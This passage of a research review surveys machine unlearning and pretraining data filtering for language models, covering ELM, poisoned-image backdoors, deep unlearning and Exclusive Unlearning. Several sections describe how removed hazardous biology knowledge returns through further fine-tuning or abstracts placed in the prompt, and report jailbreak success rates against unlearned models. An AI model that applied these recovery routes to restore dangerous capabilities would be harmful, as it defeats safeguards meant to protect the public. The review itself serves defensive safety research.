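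The method needs only a subject's name to produce a forget set, but the experiment also relied on an existing test of the subject. Zhu and colleagues tried many settings for each unlearning method and kept the three with the best balance of forgetting and retention, measuring forgetting with WMDP's expert-written questions. A developer with no test for a new subject would have to choose the settings some other way, and the wrong ones can leave the knowledge in place or ruin the model.

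No one measured how much of the subject the textbooks cover. Zhu and colleagues had two large language models pick which of two samples was more relevant to the subject, and the models usually picked the textbooks, but 20,000 sentences can all be relevant and still leave out half of a subject.

### Using the model to recognize the concept

A language model can also help to decide what should replace the unwanted text. *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), which uses the model as a kind of classifier. If a prompt begins "Here is a text about biology", the model gives a higher probability to a biology chapter than to financial news. By comparing a text's probability after different openings, a program can work out which description fits the text best according to the model.

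ELM uses two openings. One attributes the text to an expert in the target subject, for example bioweapons, and the other to a novice who knows nothing about it. For each possible next token *x* in a forget document, the program computes a new target probability:

*p*_target(*x*) ∝ *p*(*x*) × (*p*(*x* | novice) / *p*(*x* | expert))^η

Here *p*(*x*) is the original model's probability with no added opening, and η sets the strength of the change. Suppose the next token could be either the correct technical term or a vague word. The model gives the technical term a probability of 0.6 with no opening, 0.8 after the expert opening and 0.2 after the novice one. With η = 1, the technical term gets 0.6 × 0.2/0.8 = 0.15 and the vague word gets 0.4 × 0.8/0.2 = 1.6. After these two values are rescaled to add up to 1, the technical term's probability is about 0.09.

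ELM then trains the model to match these targets on the forget documents and its original predictions on a retain set. It trains only small matrices added to the early layers. For smaller models, another loss term uses text generated from the modified probabilities to keep the output fluent.

On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ELM lowered accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 71% to 32%, while RMU lowered it to 46%. MMLU fell by 2 points with ELM and 7 with RMU. On a model with 32 billion weights, ELM lowered the biology score from 83% to 33% and MMLU from 81% to 78%. The larger models wrote fluently without the extra loss term. Gandikota and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models classify text more precisely. These results seem to depend a lot on the settings, though. When Zhu and colleagues ran ELM on the same Llama model with the experts' biosecurity set, biology accuracy fell only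 to 57%.

ELM still needs forget documents. Gandikota and colleagues used 5,000 passages from WMDP's biology collection and 1,000 from its cybersecurity collection. People chose these passages, though the model's classification determines what to change within them. Zhu and colleagues used synthetic textbooks instead. With these, ELM lowered Mistral's biosecurity accuracy from 68% to 34%, but general ability fell by 23%.

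A person also has to name the subject in the two openings, and the name has to change the model's predictions. If the expert and novice probabilities are equal, their ratio is 1 and ELM leaves the prediction unchanged. This could happen with a passage useful for building a weapon that reads like ordinary chemistry. It is also hard to say what a novice at persuasion would write, since people with no training persuade one another all the time.

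### Working from a fraction of the bad data

Sometimes a developer has real examples of what went wrong, but only some of them. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, studied this with image classifiers that had learned from corrupted data. The aim is to repair the model's behavior on the affected inputs when the developer has identified only a fraction

α = (number of corrupted examples found) / (number of corrupted examples in the training data)

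They assume the corrupted examples found are a random sample of all the corrupted ones. A developer could get such a sample by carefully inspecting a random part of the training data.

In one experiment, Goel and colleagues used a poisoning attack on CIFAR-10, the collection of small photographs. They added a small patch of white pixels to 500 training images, 1% of the total, and gave them all the same label. The model learned to predict that label whenever an image contained the patch. In another experiment, they swapped the labels on half the cats and half the dogs, so the model confused the two animals. They varied α from 10% to 100% and measured accuracy on new images with the patch, or on new images of cats and dogs.

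Retraining from scratch without the identified examples, the standard for data deletion, did nothing against the poisoning when α was below 80%. If a developer finds 400 of the 500 poisoned images, the other 100 are enough for the model to learn the same association again. With the swapped labels, retraining helped steadily more as α rose. A retrained model is therefore a poor standard when the forget set is incomplete, because it still learns the unwanted behavior from examples left in the retain set.

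One unlearning method, Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), did much better on the poisoned images than retraining did. SSD estimates how sensitive the loss on the forget set is to each weight, and divides this by the sensitivity of the loss on the retain set. It then shrinks the weights for which this ratio is unusually high. Given only 10% of the poisoned images, SSD restored accuracy on images with the patch, though it lowered accuracy on other images by about 9 points. It failed completely on the swapped labels.

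Goel and colleagues attribute the difference to where the model stores each error. In the poisoned model, a few weights had extreme ratios, some as high as 800, and probably linked the white patch to the wrong label. In the model that confused cats and dogs, no ratio reached 200, so there was no small group of weights to shrink. An ability such as persuasion seems more likely to resemble the cat-dog confusion, because many different examples contribute to it. These experiments didn't test any such ability.

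Later methods improved on SSD. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) modified it to handle outliers better and reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.7% to 1.4%. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that RELOAD corrected a CIFAR-10 model with 100 poisoned images in its training data when only ten had been identified.

These successes depend on the attack. Pawelczyk and colleagues, whose tests included subtler attacks than a white patch, found that even complete forget sets were not enough. In one test, they added faint random noise to some training inputs and recorded it. After unlearning, they checked whether the model's gradients on the clean inputs still lined up with the recorded noise more than with fresh noise. A model that had lost the poisoned data would show no difference. This test can detect traces of the data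 even when the model's accuracy looks normal. *MUBox* (2025), a comparison of unlearning methods for image classifiers, also gave the methods all the poisoned data and found that success varied a lot with the type and setting of the attack.

For a dangerous capability, finding even a representative 10% of the relevant data could take a lot of work. If one training document in 100,000 contributed to the capability, inspectors would have to read about ten million randomly chosen documents to find 100 that did. They would also need a rule for recognizing those documents, which is much harder to write for a capability than for a white patch. A developer could search for likely documents instead, but the results would not be a random sample and might miss whole types of document.

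### How much of a distribution has to go

A related question is how many of the identified examples a developer needs to remove. Allouah, Guerraoui and Koyejo (2025), in *Distributional Machine Unlearning via Selective Data Removal*, treat the unwanted data as a sample from a probability distribution *p*₁ and the wanted data as a sample from another distribution *p*₂. They look for an edited distribution *p* that satisfies

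KL(*p*₁ ‖ *p*) ≥ α and KL(*p*₂ ‖ *p*) ≤ ε

KL, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, is the average extra loss from using *p* to predict data from the other distribution. Here α is the amount of removal, not the fraction of data found. A large α means the edited data predicts the unwanted domain poorly, and a small ε means it still predicts the wanted domain well.

For bell curves of equal width, they derived the exact trade-off. If D is the divergence KL(*p*₁ ‖ *p*₂) and α is at least D, the smallest possible ε is

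ε = (√α − √D)²

If D is 2, deleting all the unwanted data and keeping all the wanted data gives α = 2 and ε = 0. To get α = 3, the developer has to shift the remaining data slightly further from the unwanted domain, which raises ε to about 0.1. A developer can therefore sometimes go further than deleting every unwanted example, but this makes the model slightly worse on the wanted data.

Some unwanted examples also matter more than others. Allouah and colleagues delete the examples that lie furthest from the average of the wanted data, because these shift the overall average most. In an artificial test with two bell curves that nearly coincided, deleting 18% of the unwanted points this way achieved half the effect of deleting them all, while random deletion had to remove 65% to achieve the same effect.

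Results on real data were less favorable. To halve a classifier's accuracy on cats, the researchers had to delete 50% of the cat photographs with their best selection method, or 80% at random. For spam messages, the figures were 75% and 90%. For profane comments in a collection of toxic online posts, they were 85% and 100%, because the classifier could learn much the same thing from toxic comments that contained no profanity. Deleting 50% to 85% of the examples isn't a very small removal, and it still left half the original accuracy, though Allouah and colleagues conclude that a small forget set often suffices.

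These figures seem to conflict with Pal and colleagues' finding that a random 5% of WMDP's biology papers worked as well as the whole set, but the methods are different. After Allouah and colleagues deleted half the cat photographs, they retrained the classifier on the other half, which still taught it to recognize cats. RMU disrupts the model's response to anything that resembles the sample, and doesn't train it on the remaining biology papers. So how complete a forget set has to be depends partly on whether the method leaves out the examples or trains against them.

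Selecting examples carefully makes unlearning more efficient, but someone still has to specify the target. Allouah and colleagues start with unwanted examples already identified, for instance, with a list of profanities. Their selection method also needs examples of the data to keep, because it uses only the difference between the two collections to determine which unwanted examples matter most.

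### Unlearning without forget data

A company may want to delete somebody's data immediately and unlearn it later. RELOAD makes this possible by saving one thing from the end of the original training: the gradient of the loss on all the training data. Because the total loss is a sum over examples,

gradient on the forget set = gradient on all data − gradient on the retain set

The company can delete the forget set, compute the gradient on the retain set, and subtract it from a saved gradient for the full training set. RELOAD takes one step of gradient ascent in the resulting direction, resets the weights it identifies as most closely tied to the deleted data, and trains the model further on the retain set. When Newatia and colleagues removed a random 10% of the training images from an image classifier, its accuracy on those images ended up within 0.3 points of the accuracy of a model retrained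 without them. RELOAD also successfully removed 1% of TOFU's fictitious authors from a language model. When it removed 5% or 10%, the model forgot the authors but became less useful.

The forget set still determines the result, because the saved gradient includes its contribution and the company has to know which examples to leave out of the retain set. As Newatia and colleagues put it, "we cannot unlearn from nothing." The subtraction would also give zero in Block and colleagues' extreme case, where both gradients are zero.

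*Zero-Shot Machine Unlearning* (Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues, 2022) defines zero-shot unlearning as unlearning with no access to the forget set, the retain set or any record of the training. The method receives only the trained image classifier and the names of the classes to forget.

Chundawat and colleagues describe two methods for making a model forget a class. The first creates its own training data from random noise. It adjusts noise images to make the model's loss as high as possible for the class to be forgotten and as low as possible for each class to be kept, then trains the model on these images. The images for the forgotten class disrupt what the model learned about it, while the others replace the missing retain set. The second method trains a new network to imitate the old one, with a filter that blocks information about the forgotten class. The researchers report good results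 on handwritten digits, house numbers and CIFAR-10's photographs.

Other researchers use the term "zero-shot" more loosely. *Zero-shot Class Unlearning via Layer-wise Relevance Analysis and Neuronal Path Perturbation* (2024) excludes the original training data but allows other data about the class. In *Zero-Shot Machine Unlearning with Proxy Adversarial Data Generation* (2025), the data to be kept is missing. *Zero-Shot Class Unlearning in CLIP with Synthetic Samples* uses synthetic samples instead of real forget data to remove classes from CLIP, a model that matches images with text.

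A class label can replace a forget set because the classifier already defines the target. A digit classifier has ten outputs, one of which is the score for "8". A program can compute how any change to an image affects that score, so it can search for noise that raises or lowers it without using any pictures of eights. The other nine outputs define what to keep. This specification is complete because the model assigns every image to one of the ten classes. Anyone with some pictures of eights can check the result.

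Language models have an output for each token but not for a skill such as finding software vulnerabilities. A program could search for text that makes a certain word more likely, but predicting that word is not the same as having the skill. ELM's two openings are perhaps the nearest equivalent to a class label, since they describe the target in words for the model to interpret. However, that interpretation doesn't fix exactly what the target includes, and there is no complete list of the other skills the model should keep.

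### What a name can leave out

To use any of these substitutes, a developer must be able to name the target or at least recognize an example of it. This is easy for a digit or a white patch, and feasible for an established subject such as virology. It is harder for an ability that arises when a model combines ordinary skills, because people may not have a name for it until they see the model use it.

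A generator may miss parts of a subject even when the subject is named well. Suppose a developer asks for textbooks on cybersecurity, and none of the ten subdomains the generator lists includes the computers that control factories and power plants. The forget set will contain little or nothing about attacking those computers, and the model will lose that knowledge only if forgetting happens to spread to it from the topics that were covered. If the test questions have the same gap, the score will still fall to the level of guessing. The developer could combine lists of subdomains from several models, but models trained on much the same web text may well overlook the same things.

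The omissions could also be systematic. A textbook generator produces what textbooks usually contain, and three of Zhu and colleagues' four audiences are below PhD level. Many generators are also trained to refuse requests for dangerous details. The resulting forget set might cover the well-known parts of a subject thoroughly but miss the specialized knowledge that worried the developer. WMDP's experts started from how somebody might cause harm, so they could include material that an ordinary textbook would leave out, though only for threats they had thought of.

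## Would a capability disappear if every example of it were removed?

Removing every example would eliminate knowledge a model can get only from those examples, but not an ability it can work out from everything else it learned. The closest thing to a direct test is *pretraining data filtering*, in which developers try to find and discard every document on a dangerous subject before training begins. Because the filtered model never trained on the discarded documents, it is the retrained reference for them and shows the most that deleting them could achieve.

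### Training without the dangerous text

The best evidence that filtering works comes from biology. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights and 550 billion tokens of training text. One model received the unfiltered text. For the others, a program first removed documents on biology that might help somebody build a weapon. The filter has two stages:

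1. A large language model reads papers from WMDP's biology forget set and lists technical terms that seldom occur in ordinary text. A program then searches every training document for these terms and keeps any document with fewer than two of them. About 92% of documents pass.
2. A small classifier reads the remaining documents and estimates whether each one really concerns the dangerous topics. The program discards those that score above a threshold.

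A stricter version skips the classifier and discards every document that fails the first stage. It removed 8.4% of the documents from the main part of training and 9.4% from a shorter final part that used more specialized text. Even when the researchers used both stages throughout, filtering increased the computation required by less than 1%.

The filter starts from the same papers that unlearning researchers use as a forget set, so it can have the same gaps. For example, O'Brien and colleagues noticed that nearly all their labeled examples were scientific papers, but the same knowledge could appear in a lecture transcript, a news article or an exam. So they had a language model rewrite the papers in those forms before they trained the classifier.

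A filter can also discard more than it needs to, since a model loses little by missing some harmless documents. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a filter that caught 98% of its targets, but only 44% of the documents it discarded were targets. Such errors are one reason some researchers instead try to confine dangerous knowledge to a removable part of the network.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on two versions of WMDP's biology questions that are harder to guess, because always choosing the longest answer on the original scores 46%. One version leaves out questions that three other models could answer from the answer choices alone. In the other, the model rates each possible answer separately, so it can't compare them. Guessing scores about 25% on both. They measured general ability as the average score on four tests, including MMLU.

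| Filter in main part of training | Filter in final part | Multiple choice (%) | Answers rated separately (%) | General ability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Terms only | Terms only | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Terms only | Both stages | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |
| Both stages | Both stages | 35.3 | 25.7 | 57.4 |

When the filtered models couldn't compare answers, they did about as well as guessing. On multiple-choice questions, they kept at least half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. Some of that lead may come from general test-taking tricks, which filtering wouldn't remove. The unfiltered model was also fairly weak, so filtering had only a modest amount of knowledge to prevent. The researchers had stopped training it once it could answer half of the ordinary WMDP biology questions.

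### What it takes to bring the knowledge back

Filtering had its clearest advantage when O'Brien and colleagues trained the finished models further. They compared it with circuit breaking, which uses a forget set to push a trained model's activations for harmful text away from their original values. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text soon undid circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models' biology scores. Pal and colleagues had similarly seen hazardous knowledge return after training on 600 unrelated examples. A filtered model has no such hidden knowledge to recover, so someone has to teach it the subject.

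The researchers next tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on WMDP's biology forget set for 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with existing safeguards had. However, the attack took only about 17 hours on two processors, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run a hundred steps could run thousands more. They expect good training text to be harder to get than computing power, since WMDP's datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make.

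An attacker can also put the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues used another language model to help write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. They lacked the facts but could still read and apply a virology paper. Circuit breaking prevented models from using the abstract, and a model with both filtering and circuit breaking resisted more kinds of attack than a model with either alone. But no combination of defenses withstood an attack that trained the model further and then supplied the abstract with the questions.

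O'Brien and colleagues point out that somebody who can find the right paper may not need the model. They also suggest that a company running a filtered model on its own computers could make use of this weakness by connecting the model to a database of sensitive research for trusted users only.

The researchers also tried to strengthen the filter by adding false documents about the dangerous topics to the training data, but this often raised the filtered models' test scores. False documents shouldn't teach correct facts, so the researchers suspect that the text made the models familiar enough with biology to exploit patterns in the test. If so, a small rise in score doesn't necessarily mean that the dangerous knowledge has come back.

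### Where filtering has worked less well

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews what researchers have learned since. Filtering seems to work best when it removes an entire field of science or engineering. It has worked less well on toxic language, compliance with harmful requests, and narrow scientific topics. OpenAI found that one version of filtering was ineffective for its gpt-oss models. The reasons are hard to establish because companies often don't publish how much data they filtered.

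O'Brien and colleagues offer a hypothesis for the difference between science and toxic language. A scientific fact is precise and appears in a small share of documents, so a model that never sees those documents can't state it. Being rude requires no precise knowledge, and a model can learn it from many kinds of text. This hypothesis doesn't explain the poor results on narrow scientific topics, which might have a different cause, such as documents on related topics that contain much of the same information.

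The biggest gap in the evidence concerns skills. Casper and colleagues say it is unresolved whether filtering can limit abilities closely tied to useful ones, as attacking computer systems is tied to defending them. They also consider it unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more extensive filtering.

### Completing text that is no longer in the training data

Deleting known passages is easier than deleting a subject, but a model trained without them can still reproduce them. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.6 billion weights on educational web pages. They gave it the first 25 tokens of every training document, and it produced the next 25 exactly for about 152,000 passages. They then deleted every exact copy of these 50-token passages from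 the training data and trained a new model from scratch, which still completed about 40% of them.

Near-copies in the training data are most of the explanation. Liu and colleagues found them for every surviving passage they looked up. For example, a genealogy website used the same sentences for thousands of surnames, so deleting the page for one surname left many others to learn from. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment with another model and found that many of the passages that model had memorized were software licenses and other standard text.

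Liu and colleagues then tried a much stricter filter, which deleted any 50-token stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with a listed passage. The new model completed only about 1% of the passages, but the filter had removed 31% of the training text. The passages it could still complete were mostly predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. Deleting even a thousand stretches of Roman numerals doesn't remove the ability to count in them as long as the model can learn the rule from other documents.

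In the opposite experiment, Liu and colleagues tried to teach models texts without showing them an intact copy. They took recent texts of about 1,000 characters and made up to 2,000 damaged copies of each, for example by replacing tokens at random. With half the tokens replaced in every copy, even a model with 0.5 billion weights learned to reproduce one of the texts exactly. Larger models generally did better. A search for five matching words in a row would very probably miss such copies. However, the researchers needed the original texts to make the copies, and they found no case in which ordinary web text had the same effect by chance.

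The same thing happens with pictures. Besides their Spider-Man example, Bogen and colleagues describe a real case, the image generator CommonCanvas, whose developers trained it only on pictures with Creative Commons licenses. These included people's own photographs of Mickey Mouse, and the generator can still produce something very like him.

In all these cases, the training data still contained the target in another form, so a better search might have found it. The problem is harder when no document contains the target in any form.

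### Inferring a fact that no document states

In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein, Choi and colleagues tested whether a model can infer such a fact from scattered hints. They trained GPT-3.5 on statements of how far "City 50337" is from other cities, such as 16,900 km from Sydney. City 50337 was Paris, but no statement named the city or its country, or otherwise identified it directly. They used only reference cities at least 2,000 km from Paris, so that the model couldn't guess the answer from a nearby city, and slightly altered the distances so that it couldn't match them to memorized figures.

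One distance puts the unknown city on a circle around Sydney. The distance from a second city usually narrows this to two points, and the distance from a third usually shows which is correct. A person could do this with a globe and some string. The model received the statements one at a time during training, about 5,000 for each of five hidden cities, and its only task was to predict distances and directions.

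Afterward, the researchers asked the models which city the name stood for, with no distances in the prompt and without letting them reason in writing. The models named the right city 56% of the time, averaged over the hidden cities. They could also use what they had inferred. When asked which food was common in the hidden city, with dishes from neighboring countries as the wrong answers, they gave the right dish an average probability of 57%.

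The inference seems to have happened during training. When Treutlein and colleagues instead put up to 200 of the statements in the prompt of a copy that hadn't been trained on them, the copy essentially failed to make the inference. Models also learned how strongly a coin was biased from the results of single flips. From pairs of numbers, they learned functions such as "add 14" well enough to write them as computer code, but they struggled with more complicated functions. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the researchers compared them on, and one task was also repeated successfully with Llama 3.

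Treutlein and colleagues thought that models of the time were unlikely to piece together anything dangerous this way. The training sets in their tests contained thousands of hints about the same thing and little else, whereas hints about a censored fact would be scattered among billions of unrelated documents. The models also already knew a lot about Paris and only had to connect a new name to it. Reconstructing a laboratory method that no document describes would be much harder. On the other hand, the tests used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old, and didn't let them write out their reasoning. Casper and colleagues still consider it an open question whether models can develop unsafe capabilities in practice from filtered text.

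### When A and B imply C

Suppose that fact C follows from facts A and B. A model that knows A and B and can reason doesn't need to have stored C, because it can work C out when somebody asks. Deleting every statement of C from the training data, or putting every one in a forget set, doesn't prevent this. The developer has three options:

- make the model forget A or B as well;
- remove its ability to reason;
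- stop it from combining A with B, but let it reason normally about everything else.

Removing the ability to reason would make the model useless for most purposes. It might not even keep users from learning C, since they could ask for A and B separately and infer C themselves.

It is difficult to train a model to block just one inference. The model would have to avoid inferring C from A and B, however they are worded, and from every other set of facts that leads to C, while still using A and B in all other reasoning. Training tends to find simpler solutions, so a developer is likely to get either a shallow block, which a reworded question bypasses or a little more training removes, or a broad one that damages the model's performance on related subjects.

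Circuit breaking comes closest to this option, because it stopped models from drawing conclusions from a biology abstract in the prompt. But it blocked reasoning about the whole subject rather than one inference, and further training undid the block. Even a block that withstood further training would count as suppression, because A and B would still be in the model and a user could extract them.

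The remaining option is to remove A or B, and how much is lost depends on what else they are useful for. Bogen and colleagues give the example of high-school chemistry, from which somebody could derive the formulas of toxic molecules. No sensible developer would remove all of it to prevent that.

The argument also helps explain why filtering worked as well as it did in biology. Many WMDP questions are about what researchers observed in a particular experiment. General biology doesn't imply the answer, so a model can't derive it if the filter removes the papers that report it. Arithmetic is at the other extreme, because a few rules imply the answer to every sum. Finding flaws in software is probably closer to arithmetic than to virology, since a model that understands what a program does can often work out how it might fail. A derived capability can therefore outlast the removal of the data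 behind it if the rest of the training supports it.

### How much has to go with one fact

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, measured how much else a model must forget before nobody can deduce a fact from what it still knows. They call this *deep unlearning*. Their example concerns an invented family. Suppose a model knows these five facts:

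- T: Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross.
- A: Camila's husband is Xavier Ross.
- B: Wyatt's father is Xavier.
- C: Xavier's wife is Camila.
- D: Xavier's child is Wyatt.

The model needs to forget T. Under the rules in this example, a woman's husband's child is also her child, so A and B together imply T. Also forgetting just A or just B isn't enough, because C implies A and D implies B. The model must lose either T, A and C, which hides the marriage, or T, B and D, which hides who Wyatt's father is. Each of these sets is *minimal*, meaning that restoring any fact in it would make T available again.

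Let K be the facts the model knew before unlearning and U the facts it forgot. For any minimal set M,

recall = (number of facts in both U and M) / (number of facts in M)

accuracy = (number of facts in K that are in neither M nor U) / (number of facts in K that are not in M)

Wu and colleagues use whichever minimal set gives the highest recall. Suppose the model also knew ten facts about other people and forgot T, A and one of those ten. It has forgotten two of the three facts in {T, A, C}, so recall is 2/3. It still knows eleven of the twelve facts outside that set, so accuracy is 0.92. Anyone can still deduce T from B and C, which the model still knows, even though these scores look fairly good. Whenever recall is below 1, the target remains deducible.

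For the experiment, Wu and colleagues invented 100 people, with 400 family relationships and 300 other facts such as birthplaces and jobs, and wrote 48 rules of deduction. They taught the facts to four language models, then tried to remove 55 of the relationships, one at a time. The table gives average accuracy at settings strong enough for recall to reach at least 0.8. The last method, Who's Harry Potter, compares the model with a copy overtrained on the target and lowers the probability of tokens the copy favors.

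| Method | GPT2-XL | Phi-1.5 | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| NPO | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Task vectors | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Who's Harry Potter | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.19 |

Even in the best result, 0.77, forgetting one fact made the model lose 23% of its other knowledge, or about 160 facts. Forgetting only the target sentence was much easier, and gradient ascent did it with little damage. The two Llama models did better than the smaller ones with every method except Who's Harry Potter. Wu and colleagues suggest that larger models better capture how facts relate to one another, which helps unlearning remove the right ones.

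Most of this damage was unnecessary, because it removed facts that had no bearing on the target fact. A minimal set in this data can contain more than ten facts, but that is far fewer than 160. The methods received only the target fact, so they had no information about which others mattered. A developer could do better by working out a minimal set and using it as the forget set.

Making a fact impossible to derive is feasible for an invented family with 48 rules, although finding the best set of facts to remove is computationally hard in general, and Wu and colleagues had to use an approximation. For real knowledge, nobody has a complete list of the facts or the rules. Wu and colleagues considered using a real database but found it too incomplete. It sometimes listed one country as the neighbor of another but not the reverse. To keep a model from deriving a toxic molecule, a developer would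 need a far larger list of facts and rules, and would have to find every route to the molecule in it.

### What removal can promise about outputs

Bogen and colleagues distinguish removing information from suppressing outputs, and conclude that success at one doesn't guarantee success at the other. A company could delete somebody's phone number and retrain the model, but the new model might still produce the number because it has learned the format of phone numbers. Or a user might give the model a person's age and address, and the model might correctly infer an illness from what it learned about similar people. In either case, the company would have honored a request to delete the person's data, but that person might not feel that it had.

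A system can suppress pictures of Spider-Man only if some part of it can recognize him. A developer who uses an output filter therefore moves the knowledge from one component to another, which may be acceptable for a company that runs the whole system itself. But people who download an open model can leave the filter out.

Bogen and colleagues add that a dangerous result may depend on knowledge the model never had. In their example, a user has a recipe for a toxic molecule but doesn't understand part of it, and the model might fill that gap by explaining one ordinary reaction. No forget set could cover this without including ordinary chemistry, and a filter that checked only the model's answer would not flag it.

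### Making a capability harder to rebuild

Removal arguably doesn't have to be perfect. Taking away key facts could make a capability slower, less reliable or easier to notice, which may be enough to stop many people. Casper and colleagues likewise hope only to make harmful changes to open models sufficiently burdensome, since enough training on enough data can undo any safeguard.

There is good evidence that filtering the training data makes a capability slower to recover. A user of the filtered biology models had to find the right papers or train the model for thousands of steps, while Wikipedia text was enough to undo circuit breaking. Working out which papers to look for could be a serious obstacle for somebody with little training in biology, but it would be much less of one for an expert.

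How much less reliable a capability becomes when its examples are removed depends on how well the model reasons. Suppose a model has to rebuild a missing procedure in ten steps. If it has a 90% chance of getting each step right, independently of the others, it will complete the whole procedure correctly about 35% of the time. A better model that gets each step right 99% of the time will succeed about 90% of the time. Removing the same facts therefore protects less as models improve, and a developer can't assume that a result from a 2025 model with 6.9 billion weights will hold for a much stronger one.

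Errors also matter less when results are easy to check. If each attempt has a 35% chance of success, at least one of three independent attempts will succeed about 73% of the time. An attacker looking for a flaw in a program can run each attempt and see whether it works. Somebody trying to make a pathogen would have to test each attempt in a laboratory, which is slow, expensive and dangerous. Removing facts should therefore give more protection in biology than in cybersecurity, even if models reason equally well about both.

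A capability is easier to notice if the model has to search for missing facts or write out a long derivation. A company that runs the model can monitor both, but nobody can centrally monitor a model that people have downloaded. There could also be no search or derivation to monitor, as in the City 50337 experiment, where the model made the inference during training and later just gave the answer.

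## Can developers specify what to keep instead of what to remove?

Developers can specify what to keep if the model has a narrow job and somebody can write down what that job involves. When nobody can list every dangerous ability, developers can instead list the abilities they want and try to remove everything else, including abilities nobody has thought of.

In 2023, Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher at MIT, proposed that developers *scope* models for high-stakes settings, so that each model has only the capabilities its intended use requires. That use can still be broad. For example, an image generator can serve many purposes without being able to make fake pornography of real people. Casper distinguished active scoping, in which the developer names an ability and makes the model unlearn it, from passive scoping, in which the developer names what to keep and the model loses whatever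 it doesn't need for that. All forget-set methods are forms of active scoping. Passive scoping could in principle prevent failures that nobody had foreseen, because the developer doesn't have to describe them.

### Why ordinary training forgets so little

The simplest kind of passive scoping would be *fine-tuning*, which means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset. A developer could fine-tune a model on the wanted tasks and hope that it loses its other abilities. Large language models forget surprisingly little this way. Training the model with three weights on one input also left some other outputs unchanged. If a model already does the wanted tasks well, the gradients are small, so the weights hardly change.

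*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) cites many studies in which fine-tuning failed to fundamentally change what a model knows. One of them compares fine-tuning to changing a wrapper around a stable set of general abilities.

Fine-tuning on harmless examples can even make a model more dangerous. In *Exclusive Unlearning*, Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo-2-7B, a chatbot trained to refuse harmful requests, on medical questions and answers. The share of harmful questions it answered rose from 0.9% to 13.4%. The medical training had weakened the model's refusals without removing its harmful knowledge.

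### Forgetting everything except one subject

Sasaki and colleagues therefore added a loss that actively removes the rest. Their method, Exclusive Unlearning, works like this:

1. The developer collects examples of what to keep. In the experiments, these were 40,000 medical instructions with answers, or 40,000 math problems with solutions.
2. The model writes the text to be forgotten. A program gives it the marker that opens a user's turn, and the model writes 64 tokens of what a user might ask, followed by 128 tokens of reply. It does this 40,000 times, with settings that make the text more varied than usual.
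3. Training makes the model's predictions on its own text as uncertain as possible, while ordinary training on the retention data preserves the wanted subject.

If *p*(*x*) is the probability that the model gives to a text *x*, the loss is

total loss = λ × (average of log *p*(*x*) over the model's own texts) + (1 − λ) × (average of −log *p*(*x*) over the retention data)

The forgetting term looks the same as in gradient ascent, but the average is now over texts that the model itself produces, which makes it a measure of how certain the model is. For texts of T tokens and a vocabulary of V possible tokens, it equals

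KL(*p* ‖ uniform) − T × log V

where "uniform" means that every token is equally likely. With a vocabulary of only four tokens, the term would be 0 per token for a model that was completely certain, and −1.39 for one that gave each token a probability of 25%. It can't go any lower, unlike the loss in gradient ascent.

A model trained this way produces gibberish on most subjects. Sasaki and colleagues add a program that replaces the gibberish with a fixed refusal when the model's predictions are close enough to uniform.

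They tested the models on 217 harmful questions, then combined each question with 20 *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The table gives results for OLMo-2-7B, the largest of their four models. The alternatives that use harmful examples also trained the model on the medical data. DPO teaches the model to prefer safe replies, and SKU subtracts a task vector made from harmful examples.

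| Method | Medical questions right (%) | Harmful questions answered (%) | Same questions with jailbreaks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50.6 | 0.9 | 26.6 |
| Medical training only | 48.0 | 13.4 | 45.6 |
| DPO | 48.8 | 0.0 | 25.8 |
| Gradient ascent on 40,000 harmful examples | 46.3 | 0.0 | 41.9 |
| SKU | 48.2 | 0.0 | 6.5 |
| Exclusive Unlearning | 47.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

Gradient ascent with a large forget set stopped the model from answering plain harmful questions, but 42% of the jailbreaks still worked. Sasaki and colleagues compared the activations for different kinds of prompt and found that jailbreaks move a harmful question's activations closer to those of ordinary requests, outside the region that the forget set covers. Exclusive Unlearning also disrupts the model's answers to ordinary requests, so moving a harmful question closer to them doesn't produce a useful answer.

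Training with a forget set sometimes worked as well as Exclusive Unlearning. When the retained subject was math, gradient ascent on harmful examples let only 0.4% of these jailbreaks through in Llama-3.2-1B. Eraser, a variant that surrounds the harmful examples with random text, let practically none through in either Llama model. But Exclusive Unlearning was much more consistent. On OLMo-2-7B with medical data, 40% of the jailbreaks worked against Eraser.

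The models also stayed useful within the retained subject. GPT-5 graded answers to 216 medical instructions, and the modified OLMo-2-7B averaged 4.12 out of 5, compared with 4.17 for the original. When the retained subject was math, Llama-3.2-3B improved from 19% to 60% on grade-school problems, though training on the math data alone raised it to 66%.

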